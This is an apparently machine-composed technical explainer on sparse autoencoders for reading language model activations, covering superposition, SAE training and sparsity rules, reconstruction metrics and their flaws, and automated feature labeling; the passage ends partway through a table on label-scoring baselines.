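# Reading a language model's internal states with sparse autoencoder features

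## What a sparse autoencoder does with a model's activations

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. Anyone who runs the model can record the intermediate numbers, but they are hard to interpret because a single list may hold thousands of values and no one value has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features, from a large set. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a program or text in Chinese. Researchers use features to inspect what a model is processing, to build classifiers, and to look for problems such as attempts to trick the model or deception by the model.

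A much simpler classifier can often detect the same things, so the extra detail from a sparse autoencoder needs to be justified. A feature's name is also just someone's guess about what activates it.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention stage, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

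*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that connects the model's layers. Each stage of the model reads from this sum and adds its result back in. After layer 20, the stream at a position equals the token's original vector plus everything the first 20 layers added there. The stream at each position has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

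An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, but sometimes from the output of the attention stage or the MLP. A model's internal state means its activations at a chosen layer and token, or over a whole prompt. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a 100-token prompt yields 3,600 activations, or nearly 15 million numbers.

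### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single unit of the MLP, and its output is one number. Some neurons in image models have a clear meaning, such as a curve at a certain angle, but neurons in language models rarely do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. There is also little reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean something, because one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, without changing the model's behavior.

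The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and there are more of these directions than dimensions. An activation is a sparse weighted sum of them, meaning that only a few concepts are present at a time. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because the angles are inexact, the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others. This interference stays low if the sums are sparse.

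In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed superposition in networks small enough to plot. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposing pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This shows that superposition happens in some networks, but the researchers call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

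Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding them in a full-size model does not show that the model uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore pushes towards a neuron that fires for two inputs, even though nothing is in superposition. Some concepts also do not fit a single direction. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) reports that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

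### Encoder, decoder and loss

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE solves it approximately with little compute. Bricken and colleagues had stronger algorithms available, but part of their reason for choosing an SAE was its weakness. They worried that a stronger method might find structure that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has much the same form as one of the model's own MLP layers.

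To train an SAE, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record the activations at one place in the model. The SAE then learns to reproduce those activations. This training does not change the model, and the researchers do not specify which concepts the SAE should find.

Call an activation x, a vector of *n* numbers, and let the SAE have *m* features, with *m* usually much larger than *n*. The encoder computes a value for every feature *i*:

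fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector of *n* learned weights. The dot product wᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as wᵢ. The bias bᵢ is a single learned number that sets how large the dot product must be before the feature is active. The last step, called ReLU, takes the maximum of the result and zero. This turns every negative result into zero, and a feature with value zero is inactive.

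The decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₘ(x) dₘ

The rebuilt activation is x̂. Each dᵢ is the direction that feature *i* adds, again a vector of *n* numbers, and c is a learned constant vector, the same for every input. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to lower the average of this loss:

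L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of all feature values, where λ is a positive number that the researcher picks. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink all the feature values and stretch the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing x̂.

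A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty works. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), c is zero, and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reconstruct the activation exactly with values 3 and 4, since 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). The third does so alone with value 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty is λ times the sum of the values, which is 7λ for the first reconstruction and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower with the single feature. When there are more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many exact reconstructions, and the penalty determines which has the lowest loss.

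The encoder still has to produce the right values in one step. If its weights were the three directions, with no biases, the dot products with (3, 4) would be 3, 4 and 5. All three features would fire, and the rebuild would be (6, 8), twice the correct answer. Training has to find weights and biases that keep the first two features at zero here but let them fire on other activations when they should. The penalty also lowers the values of the features that do fire. With the third feature alone at value *v*, the loss is (5 − v)² + λv, which is lowest at v = 5 − λ/2. For λ = 1 the best value is 4.5, and the rebuild is (2.7, 3.6). *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this shrinkage and several SAE variants that avoid it, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the largest values and dropping the penalty.

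The loss does not measure what a feature means or how the model later uses an activation. If the pattern (0.6, 0.8) appears often in the model's activations on the training text, a feature for it lowers the loss even if no later layer responds to that direction. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

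### A verdict and a list of features

The simpler alternative to an SAE is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes an internal state and returns a score. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts already marked harmful or harmless, records an activation for each, and fits a weight for every entry so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful prompts. A cutoff turns the score into yes or no, a coarse classification that gives the state a single label without showing what produced that label. A probe that takes the activation x itself as input is called a raw-activation probe, and one that takes the feature values f₁(x) to fₘ(x) is called a feature probe.

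The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, which makes probes easy to compare. But when harmful prompts are rare, a detector with an excellent AUC can still raise more false alarms than true ones.

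Now take the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge". A probe for mentions of landmarks, if it worked, would return "yes". For the same prompt, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, list the five features with the highest values on the token "Bridge":

1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
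4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages
5. names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The list of features distinguishes the thing, the word, the phrase and the category, any of which could have produced the same "yes". This helps when a probe gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A landmark probe that responded only to the word "bridge" would pass this test but fail on a dentist's note about a dental bridge, and a list of features gives an investigator somewhere to look for the mistake. This example is tidy, but Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest features on a prompt often reflect syntax, punctuation or specific words rather than the concept of interest.

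*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a case closer to everyday debugging, in which a Qwen3 model received an English prompt and switched to Chinese partway through its answer. The team ranked the features by value and found a strongly active one for Chinese-language text. That explains little by itself, since such a feature should be active while the model writes Chinese. Suppressing the feature during generation was more informative, because the answer then stayed in English.

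### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

SAEs for language models became a research programme in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained them mainly on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers. By an automated score, the features were easier to interpret than the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions or the output of older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. One feature fired on apostrophes, and removing it from the activation mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next.

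A month later, Bricken and colleagues published a study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

It was unclear whether this method would work on a commercial model until Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet study in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three dictionaries on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, the average number of features active on a token, called the L0, was below 300. For the largest dictionary, that is fewer than one feature in 100,000. The rebuilt activations reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the originals (the explained variance), so up to 35% was lost.

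Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on activations from text. The features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features that the team sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

About 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 12 million in use. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough on request, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. More common concepts were more likely to have their own features. The team estimated that a dictionary needs about a billion live features before it includes one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. However,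 several broader features can together identify a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The absence of a feature from a list is therefore weak evidence about what the model is processing. The team was also blunter about safety than many later enthusiasts, writing that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

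### Dictionaries that anyone can use

Outsiders cannot use the Claude dictionaries, or the dictionaries of up to 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4, because they cannot run these models on their own machines and record the activations. Researchers outside the large companies therefore depend on open models with ready-made SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) supplied the first broad set, which covers every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

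Google DeepMind released the successor to Gemma Scope in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat-tuned versions. It includes SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. The release announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that producing the SAEs involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, which helps explain why few groups train a full set themselves.

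The other large suite is Qwen-Scope, from 2026. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but only the residual stream. Its dictionaries have 32,000 to 128,000 features, with either 50 or 100 active per token. Six of the seven models are base models, but the public mostly uses chat-tuned ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills this gap by using a public text collection to train SAEs for the chat-tuned Qwen3 models.

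Each of these SAEs is specific to one place in one model, so a feature number from one dictionary doesn't identify the same feature in another. Neuronpedia, an open website for browsing features and their labels, also hosts SAEs from smaller teams for Gemma 4, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B. The supply of SAEs has kept growing, even though the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, one of the main suppliers, wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". The team said it was releasing the suite in the hope that others would find it useful.

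## Choosing or training an autoencoder and measuring what it misses

Users of a published suite of SAEs choose a layer, a dictionary size and an L0 from the options available. Teams that train their own SAE also choose the training text and the rule that keeps most features at zero. The usual scores for comparing SAEs can be badly misleading.

### Layer and dictionary size

Many teams take activations from the middle of the model or somewhat later. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they wanted one that had many features but was not yet specialized for predicting the next token. *Less is Enough* (2026) compares three of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reconstruction was worst at layer 8, and features from layer 16 did 3.46% better than those from layer 24 at detecting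 toxic text. The toxicity result covers one task on one model, but it is consistent with the idea that late layers are specialized for next-token prediction.

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately and has room for rarer concepts, but it needs more training. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the amount of text needed before the error levelled off grew with roughly the 0.65 power of the number of features, so doubling the dictionary took about 1.6 times as much text. Processing each token also takes about twice as much computation, so the total computation roughly triples.

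Many features in a large dictionary can die, meaning they stop activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by initializing each feature's encoder weights to equal its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

Size may matter less to someone who only wants a detector. In *Less is Enough*, detection scores stayed stable across dictionary sizes.

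### How many features per token

A low L0 gives a short, readable list of features, and a high L0 gives a more accurate reconstruction. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a low L0 also corrupts the features themselves. Suppose a model represents 11 concepts on the average token and the SAE may use only five features. The SAE can then lower its error by blending concepts that often occur together into one direction, and by subtracting some of the concepts that rarely occur with them. For example, a feature for French poetry might end up with a small negative component for Harry Potter.

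In artificial data built this way, the blended dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Training at that L0 therefore leads away from the correct dictionary, and anyone comparing SAEs by reconstruction error would pick the wrong one. Too high an L0 also produced blended features, but many other features stayed correct.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many L0 values, then tested them on more than 100 classification tasks using only a few features at a time. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and even the highest settings in Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope are below 200. The best value may differ for those models, but this result is a reason to prefer the higher settings. However, Gao and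 colleagues found that features from SAEs with a higher L0 were harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens.

Teams that train their own SAEs can check for blending by measuring the angles between decoder directions. Blended features share components, so their directions are further from right angles. In the two real models, the average overlap between directions jumped when L0 fell below about 200, but in one Gemma layer it changed little over a wide range above that. The check is therefore better for ruling out L0 values that are too low than for finding the best one. The L0 at the start of training also matters. In the artificial data, SAEs that started with too high an L0 and came down to the right one learned the correct features, while SAEs that started too low never fully learned them.

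### Training text and its cost

An SAE can learn features only for what occurs in its training text, so some teams continue training on chat data before they study a chat model. How much text an SAE needs depends on the purpose. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million.

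The features themselves took longer to settle. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close counterpart in the version trained on 500 million, compared with 28.9% of those learned from 50 million. Even runs on identical text learn different features, so complete agreement isn't expected, but the share was still rising steeply. An SAE trained on a small dataset may be enough for a classifier, but a claim about one particular feature needs an SAE trained on more data.

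Which text is used also matters. Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as different from each other as possible, instead of choosing at random. In 79% of comparisons, the resulting features had labels that better predicted their behavior, but reconstruction was worse.

SAEs for large models need far more training text. Tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, according to *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* by the interpretability company Goodfire. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, Goodfire collected activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token.

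A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could finish in six hours. That is 480 GPU-hours before training the SAE. Goodfire reached this speed by modifying software designed to serve a model to many users at once, and by running the model only on existing text, because a model can process existing tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. A simpler setup on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

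A team can avoid storing activations by training the SAE while the language model runs and discarding each activation after use, as Ghosh and colleagues did. But the team then has to run the language model again to train another SAE with different settings.

### Five ways to enforce sparsity

The sparsity rule determines which of the encoder's outputs stay active. Shu and colleagues list 13 variants of the basic SAE. To compare the main rules, suppose a dictionary has four features whose encoder outputs are 9, 7, 5 and 0.2 on token A and 3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on token B.

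| Rule | Still active on token A | Still active on token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9, 7, 5, 0.2 | 3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| TopK with two features per token | 9, 7 | 3, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK with an average of two | 9, 7, 5 | 3 |
| JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 | 9, 7, 5 | 3 |

ReLU relies on an L1 penalty on feature values to keep the list of active features short. It is simple and easy to train, but it suffers from shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that when a concept is absent, the encoder's output for it is often small but still positive. Lowering the bias removes these false positives, but it also lowers the correct values by the same amount.

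TopK keeps the *k* largest outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it doesn't shrink the outputs it keeps, and the researcher sets L0 directly. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0. Its weakness is that every token gets the same number of features, so in the example it drops a strong feature on token A and keeps a negligible one on token B.

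*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens. It keeps the *n* × *k* largest outputs in a batch of *n* tokens, however they are spread across the tokens. One of the paper's SAEs used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, because otherwise the features active on a token would depend on the other tokens in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold by averaging the smallest output kept in each of many batches.

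JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θᵢ. If the encoder's output zᵢ is above θᵢ, the feature takes the value zᵢ, and otherwise it is zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active features, so it doesn't shrink their values.

These thresholds are difficult to train because a tiny change to one usually doesn't change which features are active on a given token, so the ordinary training signal is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the outputs that fall very close to the threshold to estimate how changing it affects the average loss. The threshold rises if the features just above it improve the reconstruction by less than λ. One drawback is that the researcher has to find the λ that gives the desired L0 by trial and error.

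Matryoshka SAEs address a problem called absorption. An SAE could represent a comma with two features, one for commas and one for punctuation in general. But it can use one fewer by building "punctuation" into the comma feature and leaving the general feature off. Someone who checks the punctuation feature would then wrongly conclude that a comma is not punctuation. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates this in artificial data, where a standard SAE's general feature stayed off whenever a specific one fired.

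The remedy is a Matryoshka SAE, which trains several dictionaries nested inside one another. In Ghosh and colleagues' version, which has 16,384 features, the first 512 must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 1,536, the first 3,584, the first 7,680 and the full set. Training minimizes the sum of the five reconstruction errors. Later features cannot fill gaps in the smaller reconstructions, so the first features have to stay general. A Matryoshka SAE still needs one of the other rules to decide which features are active, and Ghosh and colleagues used BatchTopK.

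*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as other types, had much less absorption, and were among the best at detecting concepts from a few features. It also notes that they do not fully solve these problems.

None of the other rules is best overall. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations as well as TopK or slightly better. BatchTopK reconstructed them better than TopK on both models that Bussmann and colleagues tried, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B were mixed. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and language models judge randomly chosen features, those from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs were about equally interpretable. For reading states, BatchTopK and JumpReLU have the advantage that the number of active features can vary with the token, and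 nesting is worth adding when broad concepts matter.

### Two quality checks

The first of the usual checks is explained variance. The share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained is the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions over many tokens, divided by the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. Explained variance is one minus that share. An SAE that always returned the mean activation would score zero.

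The second check measures how much the SAE's reconstruction worsens the language model's predictions. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation there with the reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on it. The rise in prediction loss shows how much useful information the reconstruction lacks.

This rise is hard to judge alone, so many papers convert it to a percentage called "loss recovered", where 0% means the loss is as high as when the activation is replaced with zeros, and 100% means it is the same as when the activation is left unchanged. If a model's loss is normally 2.5, but 12.5 with zeros and 2.68 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 98.2% of the loss. However, replacing the entire residual stream with zeros is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison.

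Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But they also found that a language model would need only 10% of GPT-4's training compute to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted. By that measure, the reconstruction lost a great deal.

The early levelling-off that Ghosh and colleagues found needs the same caution, because they also compared against zeros. One of their ReLU SAEs recovered 99.3% after training on 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million, so the smaller training set left about 40% more damage (0.7% versus 0.5%).

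### How one direction hides the error

Explained variance has a more serious flaw, which Delisle and Tan (2026) trace to extreme activation values in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. At a few token positions, often including the first, a few entries of a language model's activation are enormous. Early layers write these values, and later attention stages attend heavily to those tokens. The enormous values can make activations vary far more along one direction than along all the others combined. The direction of greatest variation is the first principal component (PC1).

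In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, leaving 0.112% in all other directions. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, which gives an explained variance of 99.96%. But almost none of that error was along PC1, so the SAEs missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, where most of the distinctions between ordinary tokens have to be.

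The general correction follows from splitting the variance in two. Let w₁ be the share of the variance along PC1, and call the rest the content variance. Let U be the unexplained share of the total, U₁ the unexplained share of the PC1 part, and U꜀ the unexplained share of the content variance. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared errors add up:

U = w₁U₁ + (1 − w₁)U꜀

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, U₁ is close to zero and the first term drops out. Dividing by 1 − w₁ leaves:

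U꜀ ≈ U × 1/(1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w₁ is 0.00112, so the correction factor is about 893. Multiplying the reported unexplained share of 0.00037 by this factor gives a corrected share of 0.33. Delisle and Tan also measured the content error directly in nine models, and the formula was accurate to within 0.2%. The factor varies widely between models. It was about 32 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 held 69% of the variance.

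PC1's share of the variance, w₁, also varies with the layer and the choice of tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% in the middle of the model and 11% at the last layer. Leaving out the first token reduced it from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. Anyone who reports explained variance should therefore measure w₁ on the same tokens and report the content error too.

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, is to subtract the PC1 component from every activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This requires one extra number per token.

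In Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass cut the unexplained content variance from 33.0% to 21.8%. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.065 with bypass, compared with 0.115 without it, a 44% reduction. An SAE with bypass and one fewer feature per token kept 99.4% of the improvement in content error, so the extra number does not account for the improvement. On tokens with enormous activations, the ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild PC1.

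Qwen-2.5-7B was the extreme case. In the other eight models, bypass reduced the content error by 0.8% to 4.9%, so most of what those SAEs missed was unrelated to PC1.

### Important features that do not come back

PC1 also distorts the search for important features. A common way to rank features is to set each one to zero in the reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no counterpart in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

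A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let PC1 be the horizontal axis and let the activation be (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and value 10 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with value 10, because their vertical parts cancel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the parts perpendicular to PC1 can point almost anywhere, so different runs end up with different sets of features for the same component. Removing one feature of such a pair leaves a large error perpendicular to PC1, which makes the feature look important.

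An L1 penalty rules out the pair because the pair's values add up to 20 instead of 10. This gives L1, the oldest sparsity rule, an unexpected advantage. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, at least 95% of the top 50 features recurred in every model tested. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised this share from 6.4% to 94.9% while changing L0 and content error by less than 1%. Bypass raised the share to 73%.

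The result depends partly on how the features are ranked. When Delisle and Tan ignored the loss at the first token, 70% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any retraining. When they replaced a feature's positive values with other positive values of the same feature, instead of with zeros, 83% did. With the second method, most of the top features in Pythia-1.4B still had no match.

An easy fix for a ready-made SAE is to exclude from the ranking every feature whose direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. This removed fewer than 4% of live features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then recurred.

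### What a feature list can leave out

Delisle and Tan also tested public SAEs. For each suite, the table gives the share of content variance left unexplained, as a range across the layers and settings they tried, and how many times larger this share was than the unexplained share of total variance.

| Suite and model | Content variance unexplained | Times the total figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 13–39% | 1.04–1.56 |
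| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 11–36% | 1.3–2.2 |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | 32–44% | 1.02–1.06 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B-Base, without the largest activations | 21–34% | 1.03–1.09 |
| OpenAI's SAEs, GPT-2 | 15–18% | 1.03 |

The Qwen-Scope team removed extremely large activations before training, and users should do the same. With those activations included, the SAEs for layer 7 did worse than returning the mean. Removing about 0.8% of the tokens fixed this.

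Even where PC1 causes no trouble, a public SAE typically misses between a tenth and almost half of the content variance. Some of the missing variance may be noise. Gao and colleagues found signs that some error would remain however large they made the dictionary, and they considered unstructured noise in the activations as one possible explanation. They also warned that an SAE with any error may fail to capture the features most relevant to the model's behavior.

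A concept can be present in an activation without appearing among the active features. The dictionary may have no feature for it, its feature may have fallen just below the threshold, or a narrower feature may have absorbed it. High explained variance does not rule this out, because the metric weights concepts by how much they change the activations. An SAE that explains 99.9% of the variance can still miss a concept that accounts for the other 0.1%. If no deception feature is active, an investigator cannot tell whether the concept is absent or in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

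It helps to calculate the error for the token under study instead of relying on an average. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the ordinary SAE's content error was 18 times as large on tokens with enormous activations as on other tokens. If the error is large, the list of active features describes only part of the model's state at that token. A probe on the raw activations doesn't have this limitation, because its input includes whatever the SAE left out.

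## Giving a feature a label and scoring the label

The features of a newly trained SAE have numbers but no labels. An SAE may have a million features, too many for people to study one by one, so language models write most of the labels. One model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a label. A second model uses the label to predict whether the feature fires on other passages, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

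OpenAI researchers introduced this approach for neurons in 2023. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) made it cheap enough to apply to whole SAE dictionaries. They first released their procedure in 2024, and a lot of later work follows it.

### From passages to a label

Paulo and colleagues ran language models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens where it fired and listed its value on each. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe the common pattern in a short phrase. This cost about $200 per million features. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher, and labels written by a person scored about the same.

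Some features never get a label because they never fire on the sampled text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired, so the choice of text affects which features can get a label. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to show patterns that depend on longer stretches of text.

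### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose a feature fires on "red" in the sentence "The dog chased the red ball", and its label is "color words". The second model, called the scorer, can use the label in several ways. In simulation, it predicts the feature's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In detection, it predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a sentence with no tokens marked. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and it predicts whether they fit the label. The marked token might be "red" in this sentence, or a random word in a sentence where the feature does not fire.

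For detection and fuzzing, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages on which the feature fires, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest values, and 100 on which it does not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

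A label depends heavily on which passages the first model is given. One feature fires on "buffer" but also on "buff" and "Buffy". The model wrote a label about things that separate or protect when given the passages with the highest values, and that label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When given passages from across the whole range, it wrote a label that included the other words and scored 0.95 and 0.93. The highest-value passages worked better for a food feature. They led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while passages from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored little better than guessing. Sampling from the whole range gave better scores on average.

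Running more than one test is useful because disagreements between them can reveal what is wrong with a label. One Gemma 2 9B feature scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone, and the feature fires mostly on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because...". When "is" was marked, the scorer correctly judged that the word fitted the label. Without the marks, the scorer rejected passages on which the feature fires and accepted others on which it does not. The label identifies the type of word but not the context, and such verbs occur in almost any passage.

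Another feature, with a label about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognize a marked link but could not identify which part of the link made the feature fire. Detection scores are therefore useful for flagging whole prompts, but fuzzing or simulation scores are also needed to understand what happens at one token.

### What a score of 0.8 shows

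*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a small detection test. GPT-4o mini writes a label for each of 1,000 features, then uses the label to predict whether the feature activates on each of 14 passages. Two are the passages with the highest activation, two are sampled with a bias toward high activation, and ten are random. The score is the share of the 14 predictions that are correct.

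A judge who always answers "no" is right about the ten random passages, assuming the feature does not fire on them, and wrong about the other four. This judge scores 10/14, or 71%, without using the label. The table compares this judge with three others. Balanced accuracy averages the share of firing passages a judge accepts and the share of non-firing passages the judge rejects, so a judge who always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

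| Judge | Firing passages found | Random passages rejected | Score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
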